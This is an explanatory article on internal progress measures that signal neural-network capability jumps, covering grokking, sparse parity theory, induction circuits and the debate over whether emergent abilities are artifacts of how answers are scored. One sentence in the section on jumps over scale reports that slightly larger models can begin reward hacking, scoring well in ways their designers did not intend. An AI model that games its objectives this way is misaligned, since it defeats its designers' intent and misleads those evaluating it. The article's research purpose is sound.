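# Internal progress measures that reveal neural network capability jumps before behaviour does

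## What is a progress measure, and what must it do to give warning?

A progress measure is a number that researchers compute from a neural network's internals during training. It changes gradually even while the network's behaviour stays the same. A network can show no sign of an ability for a long time and then acquire it over a short stretch of training. Such a capability jump surprises anyone who watches only the network's answers. If something inside the network changes earlier, that change could serve as a warning.

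In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell whether the first three digits of a random string of thirty 1s and 0s contain an odd number of 1s. The other twenty-seven digits are noise. The network saw the same 1,200 strings repeatedly and learned to answer correctly on those. On new strings, it did no better than chance until its accuracy rose sharply to 100%. Meanwhile, most of the numbers inside the network had moved smoothly from a solution that worked only on the training strings to one that worked on all strings. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) proved for an idealised network on a closely related task that, when the strings are long, the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the time before success.

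### How a network trains

A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using other numbers called weights, passes the results through simple nonlinear steps, and produces a probability for each possible answer. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

For each batch of examples, the training program computes a loss, a single number for how wrong the predictions are. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, which is 0.69 if it gave 50% and 0.01 if it gave 99%. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of examples on which the right answer got the highest probability. The two can diverge because the loss also depends on confidence. A network that spreads its probability evenly among p answers has a loss of log p, and *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) points out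 that a network can get every training example right at any loss below that. The same paper notes that people commonly read a flat loss as a sign that learning has stalled.

Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. It works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that helps. With weight decay added, one step is

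θₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the list of all weights after t steps, ∇L(θₜ) is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The factor (1 − λ), the weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight that does nothing to reduce the loss decays toward zero. At λ = 0.001, such a weight halves in about 700 steps.

While it was memorising, the 1s-and-0s network used all thirty digits. Its accuracy on new strings shot up once a variant of weight decay had pruned the last weights attached to the irrelevant digits. Researchers call this kind of late jump, long after a network has memorised its training examples, grokking. Whether it happens depends on the settings. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on the task and found that with too little weight decay the network never gets past memorising,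 while with too much it learns nothing.

Researchers usually save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They also repeat training runs with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and often the order of the examples, but not the rest of the training setup. Much of the evidence on progress measures comes from quantities computed on a series of checkpoints after training has ended.

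### Transformers and circuits

Large language models are transformers, and so are many of the small networks in this field. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Every layer adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the step, without some rescaling, as

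hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ holds the lists after layer l, and h′ₗ holds them after the attention part of that layer has made its addition. Attn stands for a group of attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each token it can look at, converts the matches into shares that sum to one, and adds a mix of those tokens' information in those proportions. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a block that transforms each token's list separately.

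A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the text A B C A B, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it, so the position of C records that B came before it. At the final B, an induction head finds the position with that record and predicts that C comes next. To check whether a component matters, researchers remove it (an ablation) and see whether the ability disappears.

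The induction head cannot work without the previous-token head, so the previous-token head is a precursor, an internal structure that appears before the ability it helps to produce. A precursor is part of the network, but measuring it can give a progress measure, which is a number. For instance, the share of attention that a head gives to the preceding token can be a progress measure for induction.

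### Jumps over training time and over scale

Abrupt gains occur both as a network trains for longer and between a small network and a larger one. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites an example of the second kind from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who found that as little as 30% more weights could lead to reward hacking. In reward hacking, a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

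Measuring progress towards a jump over training time is quite different from measuring it over scale. During training, small steps connect one network's weights before the jump to its weights after it. Models of different sizes are separate networks, each with its own random start, and no weight in a small model corresponds to a particular weight in a large one. A warning over scale would also have to be given as a model size rather than a number of further training steps. Most of the evidence on progress measures concerns training time, and applying it to scale requires further argument.

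### Two definitions

Barak and colleagues, who introduced the notion, define a progress measure as any function of the training algorithm's state (in plain gradient descent, the weights) that helps predict how much longer the network must train before it succeeds. If θₜ is the state at step t and training succeeds at step T, then ρ is a progress measure when ρ(θₜ) and the remaining time T − t are not statistically independent.

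This is a weak requirement, and Barak and colleagues acknowledge that trivial measures meet it. For example, a program might look for the three relevant digits out of thirty by trying all 4,060 combinations in a fixed order. It needs about 2,030 tries on average at the start, and about 530 more after 3,000 failures. Its step counter therefore qualifies as a progress measure, although the counter explains nothing. Only a memoryless procedure has no progress measure. A program that picks a combination at random each time, without recording its earlier picks, needs another 4,060 tries on average however long it has run. Barak and colleagues wanted the definition partly to show that gradient descent does not search blindly while the loss is flat, and any quantity related to the remaining time is enough for that.

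Nanda and colleagues use the same term for a metric that precedes the jump, has a causal link to it, and varies more smoothly. Their definition no longer requires the metric to predict the remaining time, but it adds the causal link, which excludes other metrics besides step counters. They give the example of cross-entropy loss in large language models, which falls smoothly with scale while scores on many benchmarks jump. The loss does not explain why the jumps happen.

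One way to establish a causal link is to change the quantity and see whether the jump comes earlier or later. Gopalani and Hu (2025) did this in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* with small transformers, whose attention patterns improve during the plateau before performance does. Intervening on these patterns changed how long the plateau lasted.

The definitions differ in practice. A step counter can satisfy Barak's definition without helping anyone understand the network. Nanda and colleagues understood one network in detail and had measures that change fairly smoothly before the jump, but they reported that they had no general way to predict when a jump would come.

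### Four tests for a warning

A useful warning takes something from each definition and adds requirements that neither contains.

To give warning, a progress measure must move before behaviour does. The lead time is the amount of training between the warning and the jump, so it depends on how researchers date the jump. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a study based mainly on small networks, dates the jump in language models from the point where performance passes a fixed level at two evaluations in a row. An earlier rule, which set the level at half of each run's maximum, failed when one set of public checkpoints contained a late outlier. Checkpoint spacing also limits the lead times researchers can establish. For example, they cannot establish a lead of two hundred steps from checkpoints saved every thousand steps.

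Progress measures also differ in what one must know to compute them. The main measures of Nanda and colleagues follow the part of the network's output that uses five particular frequencies. These frequencies were identified from the finished network, so the measures could not have been computed during the run. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapts the same measures to a task whose correct answers form a checkerboard on a 48-by-48 grid, and separates the part of the output that matches the checkerboard from the rest. This requires the solution to the task but not the finished network. Neither the solution nor the finished network would be available for an ability that nobody has yet seen or described. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes general measures that need no analysis of the task, but they are harder to interpret in terms of what the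 network has learned.

A progress measure can rise without showing when the jump will happen, because it can climb for thousands of steps with no known level at which the ability must appear. The timing also varies between runs of the same training recipe. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), a one-layer transformer learned the parts of a task in different orders and at different times depending on the random seed. A sensible forecast therefore gives a range of steps and the probability that the jump falls within it. Researchers can check such forecasts by counting how often the jump falls within the predicted range on new runs.

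The last test is how often the measure raises a false alarm, meaning a warning in a run where the ability never arrives. Lead time means little without this figure, because a rule that raises an alarm at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead and no misses (runs where the ability arrives without warning). When the ability is rare, even a modest rate of false alarms can outnumber the correct ones. Suppose the ability arrives in one run out of twenty, and a measure catches every such run but also raises an alarm in a tenth of the others. Over twenty runs, it gives one correct alarm and about two false ones.

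Counting false alarms requires runs in which the ability does not appear. But if a run stopped too soon, the alarm may have been right, because the ability might have appeared with more training. So Howe also built runs in which the ability could not form, for example by removing all repetition from the training text, so that induction would not help predict it, or by using a single-layer transformer, which cannot implement the circuit.

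### Explaining, tracking and forecasting

A measure can fail some of these tests and still be useful. If researchers can compute it only after training ends, it may help explain a jump by showing which mechanism grew during the plateau and how, but it comes too late to act on. If they can compute it at each checkpoint during training, they can track the mechanism as it forms. The measure becomes a forecast only when they use it to predict in advance when the jump will happen, so that later training can prove the prediction wrong.

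A measure that tracks a capability jump can be mistaken for one that forecasts it. Howe trained 30 small transformers, identical except for their random seed, and compared an alarm rule based on the previous-token head with one based on the training loss. The loss threshold was the best possible one, chosen in hindsight. The two rules were equally good at ranking the runs by when they jumped (rank correlation 0.977), but the median lead time was 975 steps for the previous-token head and 50 for the loss. Howe calls the loss rule a "nowcast" because it detects a jump already under way, and argues that studies should always report ranking and lead time together.

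Forecasts in this sense are rare. Barez and colleagues found that nearly all of the early-warning evidence is retrospective, meaning that researchers analyse the completed mechanism, derive a measure from it, and then apply that measure to checkpoints saved earlier in training.

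## Are the jumps real, or produced by the way behaviour is scored?

An internal measure is most useful when behaviour gives no early sign of a jump. For some reported jumps, though, scoring the same answers differently reveals steady improvement before the jump.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that simply extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict such abilities. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a nearly correct answer no more credit than a completely wrong one.

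### The arithmetic of exact match

Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all ten tokens are right, which happens with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Answers entirely right (p¹⁰) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
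| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.1 |

If a model has an independent probability p of getting each token right in a ten-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises its exact-match score from 0.1% to 35%. Each increase of 0.1 in p removes one wrong token on average, but the first increase adds half a percentage point to the score and the last adds 24.

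Schaeffer and colleagues connect p to the size of the model. They assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of weights N grows:

L(N) = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative

The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−L(N)), and the chance of getting K tokens right is roughly exp(−K·L(N)). This formula is smooth, but on the usual plot, with model size on a logarithmic scale, accuracy on long answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is an approximation, because errors on different tokens are not independent.

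Small tests exaggerate the jumps. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time, and so will look unable to do the task.

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory, Barak uses the analogy of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jumps grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. A coach who records only clearances misses the steady progress and sees a sudden ability.

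### Marking the same answers differently

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the largest with 175 billion weights. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under exact match, the ability appeared abruptly when answers were four or five digits long. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer), and the improvement looked smooth. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match.

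They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under exact match or under multiple-choice grading, which gives credit only if the option the model rates most probable is the right one. That figure alone does not show that the scoring causes the jumps, since any widely used score will account for many results. Rescoring is better evidence because the outputs stay the same. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice grading with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option, 0 for the others).

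In another experiment, the researchers produced a jump on purpose. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly with network size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply.

The effect persists in current models as tasks get longer. In *StepBench* (2026), models put the shuffled steps of a procedure back in order. GPT-5.6-sol got the exact order right 86.8% of the time with two steps and 33.1% with nine or more. A score based on edit distance, which gives partial credit, fell only from 86.8 to 76.6.

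Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the reported emergent abilities of language models appear to be products of the analysis, but they did not rule out that language models can have emergent abilities.

### When clearing the bar is what counts

Wei accepts in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that some jumps become smooth under another score, but argues that they can still be important. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help much in judging whether the model can add.

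Barak likewise rejects the view that all such jumps are mirages. Many real tasks, especially those that need reasoning, require a series of steps to go right, so success follows the same steep curve as exact match. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out the consequence for long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is about

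H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point in step accuracy therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. This calculation assumes that step accuracy is constant, but in experiments models made more errors once their own earlier mistakes were in the text. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem.

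A finer score that rises smoothly is useful as a warning only if it also indicates when the model will reach the required level of performance. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth scores could do this for exact-match or multiple-choice results. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that researchers devised the smooth scores only after they had seen the jumps. It contrasts arithmetic, where partial credit is easy to define, with a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams spent hundreds of hours writing plans for biological attacks, some with a language model's help, to test whether the model improved the plans. It is far from obvious what continuous score would have predicted how large a model must be before it helps.

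Even multiple-choice scores are hard to predict, as a later study with the same lead author found. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on each question followed training compute in five families of models. On a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When the score also depended on the probabilities of the wrong options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. The Brier score did no better, even though it is continuous.

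A model can assign more probability to the right answer and still start choosing a wrong one, because the probabilities of the wrong options change too. For example, if the right answer rises from 2% to 4% of the model's total probability while a wrong one rises from 1% to 6%, the model switches from the right answer to the wrong one.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined a wider set of published results and found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases.

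### Jumps that remain under a finer score

Some jumps remain when the scoring changes. Wei cites a BIG-Bench task on transliterating the phonetic alphabet, where the cross-entropy loss itself has a large kink as models grow. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases more systematically in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same text and tested them on twelve datasets. On eight, performance improved steadily as the pretraining loss (the average loss on the general training text) fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

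Du and colleagues rescored two of the four tests with continuous measures. The turning point remained in both the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score improved somewhat before that point, but a model can improve this score without learning any answers, by spreading its probability more evenly over options it cannot tell apart.

Jumps during training can also remain when behaviour is scored on a finer scale. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues examined public checkpoints of the Pythia language models in five sizes, with ten random seeds for each. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct token, a continuous score, stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Copying the attention patterns from the checkpoint after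 the jump into the one before it recovered most of the ability. This links the jump to a change of mechanism, but does not show that the change could be detected before the jump, because the two checkpoints were usually a thousand steps apart.

A smooth loss curve is also weaker evidence of gradual learning than it appears, because many abrupt drops at different times can average out to a smooth curve. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by when their losses fell, which separated the digit positions. To find when the model learned to carry a digit, they also had to split each example's loss according to the directions in which the weights were moving, because the ordinary loss curves did not show this skill, even for single examples.

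Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps, and that it is still unknown which of the others reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

### The same model trained hundreds of times

Both sides of the dispute usually compare one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead trained small transformers hundreds of times, changing only the random seed. In their main experiment, they trained 200 models of each size on addition problems up to length 35, then tested them on problems of length 40.

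At the smallest sizes, every copy failed. At many larger sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that mostly solved the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful copies and the average score of those copies both rose mostly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model of each size will usually get close to the most common result and so see a jump, though the same training procedure with other seeds can produce a nearly straight line.

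The two groups still appeared when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

They found a similar split in larger models. Training a large model 80 times from scratch would cost too much, so they took a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and continued its training with 80 different seeds. The training text was a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The results depended on how much of the mixture came from MMLU:

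- At 5%, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format.
- At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% (chance level) or higher.
- Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around chance or better.

A Qwen model with three times as many weights reached roughly chance level or better on every seed at 10%. The smaller model's split at 10% also appeared in the loss and was statistically significant (p < 0.001). However, these copies shared most of their pretrained weights, and much of the difference between them was whether they had learned the answer format, so the experiment is only a rough substitute for training large models independently.

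These results largely contradict the idea that an ability arrives at a fixed size. There is still a minimum size. In the addition task, with width held constant, no copy succeeded until the models had three layers. But most copies succeeded only at larger sizes, so a single series of models can jump at a size well above the smallest that can learn the task. Between those two sizes, each model either has the ability or lacks it, and only the probability of having it changes gradually. A warning about scale should therefore give a probability for each size. The failed copies can also be used to count false alarms, because they did not gain the ability even though the recipe allowed it.

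### Where an internal measure can add something

If a finer behavioural score already shows gradual progress, researchers can follow it from the model's outputs, without access to the weights or knowledge of the circuit, and an internal measure may add little. To be worth the effort, the internal measure would have to give a longer lead time or fewer false alarms than the finer score, not just than accuracy. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that RankMe, an estimate of how many dimensions a network's representations use, changes before a network learns hard tasks. A fair test of that lead would compare RankMe with the log-probability of the right answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks on any claimed jump, including using a continuous score, separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts and looking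 for internal measures that change before behaviour does.

The case for internal measures is much stronger when the loss itself stays flat. Cross-entropy already reflects small improvements in the probability of the right answer, so if it does not move, a score that gives partial credit would reveal little progress. This happens with sparse parity, the odd-or-even task with irrelevant digits.

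## How can a network make progress while its loss stays flat?

The odd-or-even task with three relevant digits out of thirty is one case of sparse parity. In general, the string has n random bits, and the answer depends on only k of them. Barak and colleagues write each bit as +1 or −1 and define the label y as the product of the k relevant bits, so y is −1 when an odd number of them are −1.

If n = 5, k = 2 and the relevant bits are the second and fourth, the string (+1, −1, −1, −1, +1) has the label (−1) × (−1) = +1. Flipping the fourth bit changes the label, but flipping the first, third or fifth does not.

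A partly correct guess at the relevant bits earns nothing. Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and someone guesses x₁x₂x₄. The guess agrees with the label exactly when x₃ and x₄ are equal, which happens half the time. Two bits out of three therefore give 50% accuracy, the same as none out of three. In general, if χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in a set S, then averaged over all strings

E[χ_S(x) · χ_S′(x)] = 1 if S′ = S, and 0 otherwise

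This is why partial-credit scores of the kind that smooth out arithmetic do not help here.

The main obstacle to finding the right set is computation, not data. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets, and each labelled string rules out about half of the wrong ones, so twenty strings usually contain enough information to identify the right set. But a method that learns only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does in practice, needs on the order of nᵏ averages at a fixed noise level, which is about as many as there are sets to try.

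### Networks that solve it anyway

Barak and colleagues tested fifteen network configurations, including two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons, single neurons with zigzag or wave-shaped responses, and a network that multiplies several weighted sums together. The strings had 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. Each batch held between 1 and 1,024 strings. Every batch was new, so the networks could not memorise examples, and the training loss also measured performance on unseen strings.

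For every combination, at least one learning rate led to 100% accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a small multiple of k. The exponent increased on longer strings, so this pattern does not extend indefinitely. A small transformer also learned the task, but only with batches of 16 or more.

In almost all configurations, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. The exceptions were networks with 100 or 1,000 neurons that raise their input to the k-th power, trained with large enough batches. Their error fell steadily from the start, so the plateau depends on the network and the training settings as well as the task.

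### Random search or steady progress

Blind search would also produce a long wait followed by sudden success, and it has no progress measure. Barak and colleagues found several facts that blind search does not explain.

The absence of lucky runs suggests that training is not a random search. A program that picks at random among the 4,060 possible sets for n = 30 and k = 3 finishes within its first hundred tries in about 2.4% of runs. Over a million training runs, no network finished far ahead of the median.

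The timing also depended mostly on the starting weights. Runs with the same starting weights but different random strings took similar numbers of steps, while runs with different starting weights took quite different numbers. If chance encounters in the data drove the search, the order of the data should have mattered much more.

If each neuron searched separately, a network with r neurons should finish about r times sooner. Barak and colleagues widened their networks to three million neurons, with 1,000 runs in each setting, and the finishing times levelled off. Extra width mainly removed the slowest runs.

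The networks also learned the parity with 49% of the labels flipped at random, which rules out Gaussian elimination as a shortcut. This standard method for solving simultaneous equations finds the relevant bits quickly when every label is correct but fails when some are wrong.

Luck plays a larger part when data is scarce. In a follow-up by the same group, *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a fixed set of strings and initially connected each neuron to only a few inputs. Some neurons happened to start with favourable connections and needed fewer examples to find the relevant bits. A wider network was more likely to contain such neurons, so width did act as a parallel search. But the luck came from the random starting weights, which agrees with the earlier finding that these weights largely determine the timing.

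### The signal in the gradient

A single neuron is enough to show where the progress comes from. Let its output be ŷ = max(0, w·x), the ReLU function, which passes on a positive weighted sum and otherwise gives zero. Start every weight at 1 and use the loss −yŷ, which falls as the output agrees more with the label. Gradient descent then changes weight i in proportion to

E[ y · xᵢ · 1(x₁ + … + xₙ > 0) ]

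where 1(…) equals 1 if most of the bits are +1, and 0 otherwise. Since y is the product of the relevant bits, multiplying it by xᵢ has one of two effects:

- If bit i is relevant, xᵢ now appears twice and cancels, because xᵢ² = 1. The product of the other k − 1 relevant bits remains.
- If bit i is irrelevant, it joins the product, which now has k + 1 bits.

The push on each weight is thus the correlation between "most bits are +1" and a product of bits, with k − 1 bits in the product if the weight's input is relevant and k + 1 if it is irrelevant. These correlations are called Fourier coefficients of order k − 1 and k + 1. For odd n and even k, the coefficient for relevant bits is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as the one for irrelevant bits, ignoring sign, so relevant bits get the stronger push when k is small compared with n.

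In the five-bit example, the push is +3/16 on each of the two relevant weights and −1/16 on each of the other three. With 31 bits, four of them relevant, the push is nine times as strong on the relevant weights as on the others. Barak and colleagues call this difference in size the Fourier gap. This single neuron cannot compute the parity, but its k largest gradients are on the relevant weights.

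Partly correct guesses do not lower the loss, but the neuron still gets a signal because its on-off switch correlates with the products of many different sets of bits. The majority of an odd number of bits correlates slightly with the product of any odd-sized subset of them, but has zero correlation with the product of any even-sized subset. When k is odd, the neuron therefore also needs a bias, a constant added to the weighted sum, to receive any signal.

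The signal is weak because the gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2). An average over B strings has a random error of about 1/√B, so reading the relevant bits from a single gradient takes on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ strings, up to logarithmic factors. In a smaller batch, noise hides the signal at any one step. But the signal pushes the weights in much the same direction each time, while the direction of the noise varies, so the difference between the relevant weights and the others grows over many steps.

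### What the theorem assumes

Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns sparse parities this way, under stricter conditions than those in their experiments. The proof requires an even k, an odd n that is large compared with k⁴, and starting weights of +1 or −1. It also requires batches on the order of nᵏ strings. For n = 31 and k = 4, that is about 920,000 strings, ignoring constant factors, whereas the experiments succeeded with batches of 1,024 or fewer.

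With batches that large, the first gradient step is enough to find the relevant bits. The training schedule in the proof then freezes the first layer and trains only the second, but the theorem does not describe a long plateau. For other common starting weights, the researchers had measurements instead of a proof. They calculated the gaps exactly for ReLU neurons on 15-bit strings, and some random starts had gaps about as large as the majority's. The gap also grew during training in a neuron with a wave-shaped response, which the theory does not explain.

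Later work found a limit to this mechanism. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that with weights drawn from a bell curve, the average squared coefficient of order k is below 6e^(−k/4). At k = 4 that bound is above 2, which is too loose to be informative. At k = 100 it is below 10⁻¹⁰, and gradient descent with a little added noise behaves almost like a random walk. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) also proves that, under some conditions, a network does not learn if its initial gradients are poorly aligned with the task. So there may be no hidden progress to measure for large parities.

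Other work has made the signal easier to use. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), each neuron receives a small pool of inputs instead of all of them. With three relevant bits, pools of 10 inputs out of 1,000 make the signal roughly a hundred times stronger, but the network needs many more neurons so that suitable pools exist for every relevant bit. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a result by Kou and colleagues, who used only the sign of each gradient entry. Their method needs batches of about nᵏ⁻¹ strings, but the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of n.

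### Calculating a plateau

To follow a whole training run mathematically, Barak and colleagues designed a simpler network, the disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the input into k equal blocks, each with exactly one relevant bit, takes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the k sums together. With the same loss as before, the average gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight, because only the product of all the relevant bits correlates with the label. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If they all start at 1, they stay equal, and

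dw/dt = wᵏ⁻¹

For k = 3 this is dw/dt = w². Dividing by w² and integrating from w(0) = 1 gives 1 − 1/w = t, so

w = 1/(1 − t)

The weight doubles by t = 0.5, reaches 10 at t = 0.9, and goes to infinity at t = 1, when the error reaches zero. It grows the whole time, but slowly at first because the growth rate depends on the weights themselves.

The accuracy responds much later. Suppose each block has 10,000 inputs. The relevant bit contributes +w or −w to its block's sum, and the other 9,999 bits, whose weights are still 1, contribute a random total that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 100. If the size of that total is below w, the sign of the sum matches the relevant bit. Otherwise the sign is as good as a coin toss. Let q be the probability that the total is below w in size. The network answers correctly if this happens in all three blocks, and half the time if it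 does not, so

error = ½(1 − q³)

An error of 49% requires q³ = 0.02, or q ≈ 0.27. On this bell curve, this value corresponds to w ≈ 35, which the weight reaches at t = 1 − 1/35 ≈ 0.97.

| Share of the training time (t) | Relevant weight (w) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 49.97% |
| 0.971 | 35 | 49% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 34% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 6.5% |
| 0.9975 | 400 | 0.01% |

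The error therefore stays above 49% for about 97% of the run, although the weight grows 35-fold in that time. Barak and colleagues' Theorem 6 makes the general claim. Let n′ be the number of inputs per block, T(0.49) the time at which the error falls to 49%, and T(0) the time at which it reaches zero. For k of 3 or more,

T(0.49)/T(0) ≥ 1 − O((n′)^(1−k/2))

The O(…) term is the share of the run left after the plateau, up to a constant factor. For k = 3, it shrinks as 1/√n′, so making the blocks four times as long halves the remaining share. For blocks of 10,000, 1/√n′ is 1/100, and the example's 3% is about three times that. With k = 4 and the same block length, the plateau takes up 99.96% of the run by the same calculation. The theorem holds when the starting weights on the relevant bits have a positive product, which is true of half of random starts.

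Strictly, the error stays flat, not the loss. The exact average loss in the example is −w³, which falls from −1 to −1,000 by t = 0.9. But single outputs are typically around a million in size, so the average over a batch of 1,000 strings has a sampling error of about 30,000, and in practice the loss curve would look flat too. Measuring behaviour precisely enough to reveal the progress at t = 0.9 would take millions of test strings, although the weight itself has already grown tenfold by then.

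Theorem 6 assumes infinitely small steps along the exact average gradient. For ordinary training in batches, Barak and colleagues proved that the disjoint-PolyNet succeeds within about (n′)^(2k−1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. Exhaustive search would give a much stronger guarantee, since there are only (n′)ᵏ possible sets.

### How far the weights have moved

In a standard network nobody can write down such a simple equation, so Barak and colleagues looked for a number to plot beside the loss. They chose the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value:

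ρ = maxᵢ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|

The reasoning treats each weight as a random walk. Noise from the batches moves a weight a distance that grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a steady push moves it in proportion to the number of steps. Even a weak push therefore eventually moves the weight further than the noise does. Suppose the push is 0.001 per step and the noise is 0.05 per step. After 100 steps, the push has moved the weight 0.1 and the noise has typically moved it 0.5. After 10,000 steps, the push has moved it 10 and the noise typically 5.

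For comparison, the researchers also trained on random labels, which contain nothing to learn, and the largest movement grew as expected from noise alone. On the parity task, it rose clearly above that level while the loss and accuracy were still flat. In plots of the individual weights, the relevant ones drifted away from the rest, and the loss began to fall only once they were larger than all the irrelevant ones.

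### Flat losses in other tasks

Gopalani and Hu intervened on a network's attention patterns, whereas Barak and colleagues only observed the weights. Gopalani and Hu trained a one-layer transformer to add each of 16 numbers to the one before it and give the remainder after division by 17. Their progress measure, the share of attention on the positions needed for each answer, rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. Part of that rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely changed. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start made the network learn sooner, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 delayed learning.

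During the plateau in that experiment, the transformer tended to repeat the same output token, but it did so less often over the same hundred steps. Counting repeated tokens would therefore have given a sign of progress without access to the attention pattern.

Training loss can also be flat because the network already gets every training example right. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* describes a network that learned to add numbers modulo 31 from part of the addition table. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, in all 20 runs, training accuracy stayed at 100% and training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on the remaining sums rose from zero to above 90%. The training rule took steps of a fixed length however small the gradient was, so the weights could keep moving. When the researchers fitted a separate output layer to the network's hidden features, using only the training sums, that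 layer reached 90% on the remaining sums more than 3,000 updates before the network did. Unlike in sparse parity, an ordinary test on unseen examples would also have revealed the improvement, but later.

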